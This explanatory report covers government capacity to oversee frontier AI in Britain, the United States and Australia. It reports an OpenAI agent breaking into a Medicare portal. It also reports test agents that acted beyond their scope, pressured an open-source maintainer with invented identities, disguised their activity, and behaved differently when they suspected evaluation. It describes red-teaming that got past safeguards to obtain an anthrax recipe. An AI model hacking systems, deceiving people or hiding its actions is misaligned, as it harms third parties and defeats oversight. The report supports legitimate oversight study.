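# Whether governments can build the capacity to oversee advanced AI, and what depends on it

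## What must a government be able to do to oversee advanced AI?

Government oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI companies are building, judging how dangerous it is, and acting on that judgment. It centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and on frontier developers, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models write software, find and exploit security flaws, and increasingly work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. A common measure of their ability is the length of the tasks they can finish about half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington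 think tank, put OpenAI's GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes on software tasks, compared with five minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. A year after that report, METR, an independent evaluator, measured up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks.

Most of the people who understand advanced AI models work for the companies that make them. Egan and colleagues attribute this to who built the technology and who paid for it. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the way in developing nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but private companies have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone were forecast to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. The private sector owns almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States, which houses about three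 quarters of the world's total. A government that wants to check a company's claims about a model therefore needs people whom the companies also want to hire, and access that often only the companies can give.

### State capacity and its parts

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve the goals it sets itself, a definition close to the one in Jennifer Pahlka's *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, argues that American legislatures have often passed the laws a problem called for, but that government then achieved only part of what those laws intended. By this definition, an AI safety law adds nothing to state capacity until someone can carry it out.

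A government's capacity to oversee AI can be divided into three kinds. Technical capacity is the people, computing power and access to models that let a government judge for itself what an AI system can do. Administrative capacity is the ability to hire, buy, make rules, inspect and enforce quickly enough to be effective. Political capacity is the ability to decide on oversight, fund it, and maintain it despite opposition and changes of government.

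The different kinds of government capacity depend on each other more than separating them suggests. US federal law on information security lists some three hundred protective measures, from which a competent software team should pick those that fit its system. Pahlka reports that teams routinely have to implement all of them. Every layer of managers must approve a launch, but few managers know which measures matter, and nobody wants to be blamed for leaving one out. A shortage of technical capacity high in the hierarchy thus causes a shortage of administrative capacity everywhere below it, and the extra work can take months or years.

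Capacity differs from authority, which is the legal right to act, and from will, which is the wish to act. Pahlka describes a government office that had both authority and will but still struggled to make a simple hire. In 2017 the Defense Digital Service, a technology team at the Pentagon, held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team urged him to apply for a job. A human-resources officer rejected him in the first round, seeing no connection between his résumé, which was mostly a list of programming tools, and the official job description. When the team intervened, he was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. The civil service's merit rules let experts assess applicants, so the law did not prevent the hire, but many officials believe the rules forbid such assessments. Cable got the job only after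 a series of increasingly senior officials intervened.

The more common worry about AI is that governments will have authority without the capacity to use it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can order a company to be transparent but be unable to tell whether it has complied. They also argue that the EU's AI Act, which scales companies' duties to the potential harm, has no theory of whether regulators can act on those duties. The reverse also happens. A government institute may have excellent researchers who find a dangerous ability in a model, but no power to do anything except tell the company.

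Political will is different from political capacity, though the two are easily confused. A minister who wants strict oversight can lose the budget vote, or win it and then see the next government close the oversight office. Seriousness requires more of leaders than will does, because they must be ready to spend money and political capital on the problem and to act on unwelcome evidence about it.

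### Five tasks

Oversight comes down to five tasks, each with its own needs.

| Task | Staff | Access | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what developers are building | Analysts who can read technical documents and know people in the industry | Company test results, incident notices, whistleblowers, models still in internal use | A right to demand information; legal protection for whistleblowers |
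| Judging the risk | Machine-learning researchers, with specialists in fields such as hacking and biology | The model itself, including versions without safeguards; computing power; secret intelligence | A right to test, or a company's consent |
| Deciding what to do | Policy staff and lawyers with a direct line to ministers | Test results while they are still current | A mandate to make and change rules; a budget |
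| Making developers comply | Inspectors, investigators, litigators | Company records, logs and staff | Orders, fines, the ability to halt a model's use |
| Responding to incidents | Security teams on call; crisis coordinators | A contact at the company who answers at once; a record of what the model did | A right to urgent information; emergency orders |

Testers want versions of a model without safeguards because refusals hide what the model could do for someone who got round them. Models in internal use also matter because a developer's staff may run a system for months before customers see it, and some systems never go on sale. Judging risk also takes national security expertise. Egan and colleagues write that the private sector lacks both this expertise and the commercial incentives to manage these risks in the national interest. Technical talent alone would not close that gap, which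 is an argument for having testers inside government.

Deciding is the hardest of these tasks to time well, though it seems to need the least equipment. The earliest rules for a new danger must rest on projections because the evidence does not exist yet, but if a government waits for the evidence, the remedy may take longer to develop than the danger did. Procedure adds further delay. Pahlka cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that an agency takes four years on average to make a rule through public notice and comment. In general, technology changes faster than law and institutions can adapt, a difficulty scholars call the pacing problem.

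Egan and colleagues divide the same work into three capacities. Situational awareness is the ability to monitor new AI capabilities and risks and to understand what they mean for security and society. Policy agility is the ability to change policy quickly when risks appear. Incident response is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong. Situational awareness covers both learning and judging, and merging them has a drawback because either can fail without the other. An office can receive a company's full test report but have nobody who can spot the weak step in it, or it can employ the right researchers but never get access to the model.

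The larger difference is that the CNAS framework has no counterpart to the task of making developers comply. None of its nine recommendations concerns inspectors or penalties. The nearest is a plan for mandatory information-sharing and testing if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. This gap is strange because the same report predicts that voluntary commitments will probably fall short as transparency grows more costly for the companies. Egan and colleagues likely left enforcement out because they were writing for an administration that had made removing barriers to AI its first priority, and they took care to promise risk management without overregulation. Their list does cover preparation more fully than the five tasks do. It calls for contingency plans written before a crisis, joint exercises with companies, and a review after each incident so that the lessons reach the people who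 watch for the next one.

Different kinds of public body oversee advanced AI. Testing institutes without legal powers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), examine models largely by agreement with the companies. Regulators, such as the EU AI Office, can demand information and impose penalties. Security agencies gather secret intelligence and defend networks, and some now treat AI systems themselves as a hazard. *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, warns businesses about systems that act against their developers' intentions, and Australia has since had such a case.

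### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme. On 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found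 no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal only when OpenAI told it. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on the Guardian and other outlets, counts 84 days between the breach and that notice. OpenAI says it did not know about the breach for about the first 55 days; its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell the government because it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. A legal duty to report could have shortened only those 29 days. Detecting the breach sooner would have required better monitoring, by OpenAI of its agents or by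 Services Australia of its servers. Testing models before public release would not have helped much, since this agent was not a public product.

The government had judged the general risk quite well. On 23 June, four days after the breach, Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported a joint alert about AI-powered attacks. According to Cyber Daily, the advice included cutting needless internet connections, patching faster and dealing with old systems. Officials behind the government's security rules, the Protective Security Policy Framework, likewise warned agencies of a "vulnerability storm" in *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that the officials also said agencies did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. This advice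 was sensible, but none of it mentioned that an agent had already been inside a government server.

The problems after OpenAI's email arrived were administrative. The company sent it at 2.42am on 10 September to a public tip address that staff checked once a day. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, although the email had offered a briefing. CyberMaterial's *Australia's Cybersecurity Agencies Reform* (2024) had already reported that the national auditor found the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective".

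Slow handling also made it harder to judge what kind of incident this was. Staff knew how to confirm and fix the software flaw. Other people were responsible for deciding whether an AI agent hacking a government while trying to answer a research question was a new kind of event, and they did not yet know about the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that uncertainty on this point kept the wider implications from getting early attention across government. It judged the procedures sound for malicious attacks but unfit for identifying novel incidents of this sort. The defence minister, Richard Marles, instead stressed that the agencies overseeing cyber security were among the best in the world. His view and the review's findings can both be true. The AI Safety Institute already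 existed, but it could not help for nine days because it had not heard about the incident.

The Australian government had almost no power to make OpenAI comply. Earlier in the year, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) had set out a plan to rely on existing laws, alongside a new safety institute. But ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) noted in November that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. A duty on AI companies to report breaches was still only a possibility for laws from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The government relied on publicity for what it did get from OpenAI. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted to an Australian inquiry that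 its first responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported. A state may have very little hold on a foreign company that can reach its systems from abroad. PM&C recommended that Australia encourage frontier developers to set up research and training in the country to gain leverage over them.

Deciding was the fastest step. On 10 November, two months to the day after the email, the government said it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a plan for a dedicated regulator with power to penalise companies that breach safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The review also suggested a criminal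 offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. The government clearly intends to act but does not yet have the authority. It has yet to set the penalties, and legislation is due in 2027. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked about the people who are to test the models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" The society publishes Information Age and represents technology workers, so it has an interest in the matter, but the question is the right one.

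## How did Britain build an AI testing institute inside government?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has employed technical staff since 2023 and now has more than 100. Many of its researchers used to work for the companies whose models they now test. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). But AISI cannot order a company to do anything, and in September 2026 a request from the White House put its access to the newest American models in doubt.

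### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He recalls them saying that AI was speeding up at a pace that surprised even them, with large consequences for jobs, government and national security. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, May 2026) traces the institute to that meeting. The government set up a taskforce the same year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became its core. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Peter Wallich, a former risk adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the new name reflects a focus on larger-scale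 risks, including cyberattacks.

AISI has now worked under three prime ministers, through a change of governing party, and has stayed close to each of them. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was both AISI's chief technology officer and Keir Starmer's AI adviser. In September 2026, under Andy Burnham, she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ollie Ilott leads the taskforce, which sits in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). AISI can therefore get a worrying test result quickly to the people who can act on it.

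The institute has much weaker legal backing than political backing. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could shrink or merge it without an act of Parliament. Its latest directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. In October the government had announced AI security plans that included changes to legislation (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). A month later, AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that only new legislation could give it that power.

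### Money, pay and the "tour of duty"

The government has put £360 million into the AI Security Institute, The New York Times reports. The institute's website lists a budget of £66 million per financial year, with long-term commitments, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. £66 million is tiny compared with what the large technology companies invest in AI, but most of their money goes on building and running models, and testing a model costs far less.

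Below the senior leadership, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is outside the normal civil service scales but still far below what the companies offer. Many of them gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. Some call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", and people are probably more willing to take a large pay cut for a few years of public service than for a career. The work also appeals to researchers because they get to attack models from across the industry, while a safety researcher at one company mostly studies that company's models. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

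Good pay would not have been enough to recruit these people through the sort of hiring process that rejected Jack Cable at the Pentagon. Wallich says that well-meant practices such as name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. AISI piloted "Class Approvals", a way to hire specialists faster while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. Wallich says other obstacles remain, including rigid promotion structures and a slow security clearance process that can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. Slow clearance hurts AISI in particular, because it recruits internationally and its ties to the intelligence agencies are one of the few advantages that a private testing company could not match.

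Recruiting from the industry also creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he has called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. Britain's general rules require civil servants to declare such interests and allow departments to put conditions on the jobs they take when they leave. Future jobs are a harder problem than shares, because someone who joins the government for a short period may well expect to return to the industry, possibly to a company whose model they are testing now. A long compulsory gap between the two jobs would reduce that risk, but it would also put off people who come only because the stay is short.

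### How AISI tests a model

By agreement with AISI, a developer lets it use a model before release, often through the same kind of connection that a paying customer would have. For some tests, the developer also switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's researchers then measure what the model can do. In cybersecurity, they often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data, the "flag". They run the model as an agent, with software tools and a limited amount of computing power, and repeat the exercise many times because the model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Inspect, the software that AISI wrote for running such tests, is free for anyone to use.

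A separate team attacks the safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. The New York Times watched four of its members try to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked in various ways. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

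AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells AISI what it has done. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence scientists, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and it keeps testing models after their release. Finally, AISI publishes some, but not all, of its work.

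### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to late 2025. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every one. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Several hours would be enough to stop a casual user, but not a determined group with a couple of days to spend. ChatGPT's safeguards lasted six hours in 2026, which does not suggest another improvement of the same size.

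AISI's best-known result came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access to the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Around the same time, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

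The length of the attack matters because small failure rates compound over many steps. If one failure ends the attack, a model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete all 32 steps in about 19 percent of its attempts (0.95³²). At 98 percent per step, it would complete them in about 52 percent. A modest gain in reliability can thus turn a model that rarely finishes into one that often does, and a government that tested only single steps would hardly notice the change.

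The same arithmetic helps to explain a briefing that AISI published in July 2026. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI said that nobody should read a measurement of a model's cyber risk without asking how much computing power the testers used. If the imaginary model gets one more try at every failed step, its success rate over the whole attack rises from 19 to 92 percent. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and some failures would alert the victim. Tests that use little computing power therefore understate the risk, and AISI warned that this could distort decisions about whether to release a model. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," AISI wrote, which is a problem for any government hoping to do this on a small budget.

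The AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap roughly measures how much warning a government has. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a dangerous ability that AISI finds in a closed model today may be available to everyone, without a company's safeguards, in about half a year.

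### An incident of AISI's own

In July 2026, AISI's cyber tests of seven models led to the kind of behaviour they were meant to guard against. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted outside the intended scope of the test, 19 times in all. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a real attacker would have, and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

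In the worst case, the agent looked up the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and pressed one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. General network monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, but nobody had set up live monitoring for the evaluation. Some of the prompts were also misconfigured.

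AISI published a report on the incident in early August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its work. The institute deserves credit for its openness, but the pause lasted for most of two months in a year when developers released new frontier models every few weeks. A body that runs dangerous models without their safeguards needs excellent researchers, but it also needs the habits of a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. AISI acquired some of those habits only after the accident.

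### Models that suspect a test

The incident also bears on evaluation awareness, a problem that more money and better security will not solve. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines it as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Some of these tests are alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave rather than what it is able to do. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

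A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass every test it suspects, just as a model that always behaves well would. Testers can tell the two apart only when the model doesn't suspect a test, and if it suspects one 96 percent of the time, that leaves about four cases in every hundred. Even those cases are doubtful, because a model can recognize a test without writing so in its reasoning.

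The figure does not show that suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did. A model could consider every time that it might be in a test, without believing it, and act the same regardless. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But as cheema objects, Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. A government would need to know both to correct its own results.

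A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the July exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since the model's targets in July were real even though it believed they were not.

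Tests of ability suffer less from this problem. A model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, even if it suspected it was being tested. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have done badly on purpose or might only have needed a larger budget. AISI can therefore give ministers much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

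### Access by consent

This testing depends on companies agreeing to it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Five months earlier, AISI had been the only foreign government body with access to Mythos Preview.

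The administration reversed its position in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will have privileged access. They want it to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as research on how to verify what AI developers and agents are doing.

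Britain could make testing a legal condition of selling a model in the country, but that rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to a set of American organisations. Where the rule did apply, a company that wanted British customers would have to weigh it against a request from Washington. A legal right to test would help most when a company was simply reluctant, and much less when a foreign government objected. AISI doesn't need such a right for open-weight models, which it can download without asking anyone.

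It is less clear how much AISI learns about the way companies make their models. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, but AISI's website claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be accurate if the companies describe their methods in general but withhold the data and training details of particular models. Those details matter to testers because a good score means less if the developer trained the model on examples resembling the test.

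AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. It has good reasons not to publish a working method for getting anthrax recipes out of a chatbot, but secrecy makes it hard for Parliament or outside scientists to judge whether the institute is too lenient with companies whose goodwill it needs for the next test. The August report named the models involved and AISI's own mistakes, which is some evidence that the institute is not too lenient.

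### What other countries could copy

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. The software is the easiest part for them to adopt. Several national institutes already use Inspect, and in June 2026 AISI released more of the tools behind its tests. Special pay and faster hiring require a political decision but no unusual resources, and most rich countries could afford £66 million a year. A government unwilling to spend that much might do better to rely on another institute's results than to run cheap tests of its own, because cheap tests tend to understate what a model can do.

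Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Legislation cannot make a prime minister take a personal interest in AI. AISI can also hire from and work with a cluster of British AI safety organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the testing company Apollo Research, which took years to grow. Early access to unreleased models may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Britain was the first to get it, and developers in a hurry will not readily give the same access to a dozen governments, each with its own tests and security weaknesses.

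Australia set out to follow the British example. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute in 2026. In May the two institutes agreed to work together on good testing practice and to share research findings, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). By September, however, Australia's AI Safety Institute did not have the same place in government. It did not hear about the Medicare breach for nine days, while AISI had a senior leader advising the prime minister. The regulator that Australia now plans would have the authority that AISI lacks, but the country would still have to find testers. British findings shared under the May agreement could fill part of that gap, but only as far as AISI is free to pass on what companies have shown it in confidence.

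## How has the United States' capacity to test AI changed?

The United States announced its AI testing institute in November 2023, the same month Britain announced its own. Three years later the American institute is on its third name, has no permanent director and has roughly a ninth of its British counterpart's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. But in June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, a central role in assessing frontier models. American testing capacity may have either shrunk or moved to where outsiders can't see it.

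### One centre, three names

The Commerce Department placed its U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not police companies. Like AISI in Britain, the institute depended on companies' consent. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

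The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term. NIST had just lost its director, and Fortune (2025) described fears of layoffs at both the institute and NIST. Kelly wrote on leaving that no other group in the US government had the same technical skill. She may have been biased towards her own team, but if she was right, the government had no other team that could replace it.

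In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes this as a shift from safety towards innovation. But testing continued, and in May 2026, a month after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

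Keeping a director proved harder. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to the White House discovering that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, which is that Burns was still being onboarded when it chose someone else. Either way, researchers at frontier developers could see that their experience might count against them in Washington. AISI, by contrast, recruits many people with that experience.

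The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July, three months after his appointment, as the department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

The centre was renamed again that autumn, and this change seems to have had less to do with policy. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. Researchers usually keep that term for systems far more capable than people, but in federal documents it now means AI in general. NIST's general page on AI, for example, is titled *Super intelligence*. By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing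 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Silence, and a line to the White House

By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation that month. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre was still not publishing.

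Two former government officials said in the same story that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers and to the new Super Intelligence Force, which he had announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

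Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings that the industry disliked. The centre's independence was never very secure, although the story calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. No statute establishes the centre, and a president can already give orders to the department. Its findings were protected mostly by custom, and also because anyone could read the published ones. An informal reporting line weakens that custom without replacing it. A formal transfer would at least have left a document stating who may see a result, change it or hold it back.

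### How small is $10 million?

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, while Winter and Bullock, who argue for building the capacity to regulate AI before writing strict rules, say roughly a tenth. AISI gives its budget as £66 million per financial year, which is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, or 8.6 times the American figure. Exchange rate movements and rounding can account for most of the difference between the two estimates.

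The £360 million that the British government has put into AISI covers several years, so it is not comparable with the American centre's $10 million. Comparing them would make the American centre look almost 50 times smaller than AISI. The £360 million equals about five and a half years of AISI's present budget, and the institute is only three years old, so the total probably includes money promised for later years.

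If one expert costs $300,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing power. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff. But the $10 million excludes whatever the NSA and other security agencies spend on testing, and that omission has mattered much more since June 2026.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump pulled an earlier version of the order in May, hours before its signing ceremony, out of concern that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before others received it, and some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal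 Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, develop a classified benchmark: a standard set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department.
2. The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Pentagon, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
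3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to its other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses, especially in critical infrastructure, before attackers have anything as good.

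The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The government could therefore see a model earlier than a normal pre-release test would allow. But 30 days is the maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a company could hand over a model for three days and still be taking part.

The order leaves out many of the risks that governments worry about. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a chemical weapon or tended to deceive its users. The order has no procedure for a model that scores alarmingly high, and it states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if large developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. Agencies must pay for all of this work from their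 existing budgets.

The text does not mention the centre. The Commerce Department has a say, through NIST, in how the benchmark and the access arrangements work, a role that BGR says was added to the May draft. But the department is not on the list of officials whom the NSA director must consult about the threshold. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. *Trump's New AI "Tsar" Has Already Resigned* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian digest of American reports, notes that the Commerce Department took part but that the White House did not name the centre.

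### Voluntary, up to a point

Events in June made the scheme look less voluntary than its text suggested. According to Syzov, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, and did not make its reasoning clear. The department lifted the ban by the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans. Meanwhile, OpenAI appeared to be releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small set of American companies, at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats both cases as proof that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice.

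That conclusion goes a little too far, since the ban rested on export law, which the government could have used without any order. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its main product for weeks will think carefully before refusing a request from the same government. AISI, by contrast, can only make requests. The June ban therefore showed that the US government has a strong capacity to act, but it revealed little about the government's capacity to judge, because outsiders could not tell whether a test result, a classified warning or the administration's quarrel with Anthropic had led to it.

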